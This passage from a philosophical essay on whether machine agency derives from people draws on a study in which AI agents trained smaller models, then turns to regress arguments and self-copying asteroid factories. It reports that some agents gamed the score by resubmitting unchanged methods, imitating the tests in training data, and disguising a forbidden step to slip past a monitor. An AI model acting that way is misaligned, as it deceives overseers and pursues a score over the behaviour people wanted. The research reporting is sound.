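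The people chose the ten faults and the tests for each. They set the budget, disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test secret to see whether the improvements carried over. They also chose the agents' target, which was to raise the geometric mean of the test scores. Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training had closed. If a method closed 50% of the gap on two tests and 2% on another, the ordinary average would be 34%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 17%. This formula pushed the agents to improve every part of the model's conduct, including the parts they found harder to improve.

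Within these limits the agents chose the methods and the training data, and the best methods improved the models on the secret test for all ten faults. The agents could not train the models on text from Claude or any larger model, which could have passed on Claude's behaviour, and 74% of their methods drew on the small model's own answers. The people's tests probably shaped the result more than the agents' character did.

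Chen and colleagues also varied the human contribution. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, started one run from each, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. However, training against a single test instead of several produced improvements that didn't carry over. In this experiment, people had far more influence through the tests than through the ideas they suggested.

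Researchers who had never heard of the project also contributed to it. For flattery, 98% of the methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper. When the agents worked without the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only single runs. These researchers' work helped shape the trained models, but nobody would say that the models act on their behalf.

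Aims also changed in the middle of the chain, where some agents pursued a higher score instead of the better-behaved model that people wanted. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and the team reported none of those 39. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection and that a more determined agent might succeed.

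In an additional experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, but could choose only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's score in simulated adversarial conversations to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it was working to raise this particular score and people had already given the early version some alignment training. Still, a machine chose the examples that changed a stronger machine's conduct. Anthropic's aims reached that model through the tests, and nothing in Sonnet 5's task would have led it to correct for anything the tests missed.

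### Where does the chain begin?

The sceptic traces a machine's agency back to people, however many generations of machines came between them. This raises the question of where people got their agency. Either the chain of derivation goes back for ever, or it starts with an agent whose agency was not derived from another.

The chain of agents on Earth can't go back forever, because life here is only about four billion years old. An endless chain would be a strange explanation anyway. If a book had passed through an endless series of loans, each loan would explain how the next person got it, but nobody would ever have bought or printed it. A believer can start the chain with God, but then, by Berkich's premises, people aren't agents.

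Most sceptics would deny that every agent needs an earlier one. They can say that only designed things do, and that nobody designed people. This stops the regress, but it means that agency can come from things that aren't agents, much as Dennett traced purposes to mindless selection. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask where evolution itself comes from, if it is the source of rewards. They look for an answer in research on the origin of life, and hold that evolution is necessary but not sufficient to explain agency. Whatever the full explanation is, there was a time before any agents existed.

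Agency may have appeared gradually, without a first agent, just as mammals appeared without a first mammal. Dennett borrowed a puzzle about this from the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal seems to have a mammal for a mother, so if there has ever been a mammal, there must have been infinitely many. There haven't been, so it follows that there are no mammals. The argument wrongly assumes a sharp boundary between mammals and other animals. Some animals were neither clearly mammals nor clearly not, and their descendants were mammals.

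If agency could appear gradually among animals, the sceptic has to explain why it couldn't appear partway along a chain of machines. Suppose people build a machine that builds another. The sceptic holds that the first machine is not an agent, so the second comes from something that isn't an agent, as the earliest agents on Earth did. The sceptic can object that an agent directed the second machine's development only if the people directed it through the first. That objection again assumes that derivation is transitive, and the only kind of derivation that would help the sceptic is tracking.

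Sometimes people do direct how machines build other machines. Chen and colleagues set the tests, watched for cheating and threw out what they didn't want, so their aims shaped the final models. Suppose instead that a mining company sends a self-copying factory to the asteroids to look for nickel, and humanity then dies out. The factories keep building factories, with occasional mistakes, and the ones that are better at getting copied become more common. Ten million years later, their descendants ignore nickel and hunt for ice, remember where they found it, and change course when a rival gets there first.

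The sceptic might accept that these machines are agents and say that evolution made them so once the miners were gone. But then a machine's agency doesn't stay derived for ever just because its lineage began with a designer, and a machine that learns without supervision might develop agency of its own in less than ten million years. The sceptic might instead insist that the hunt for ice still belongs to the miners. But the miners didn't authorise it, and their factories' descendants might be hunting for ice even if the miners had wanted gold. Only ancestry connects the miners to the hunt, and descending from microbes doesn't make the miners' own actions belong to microbes.
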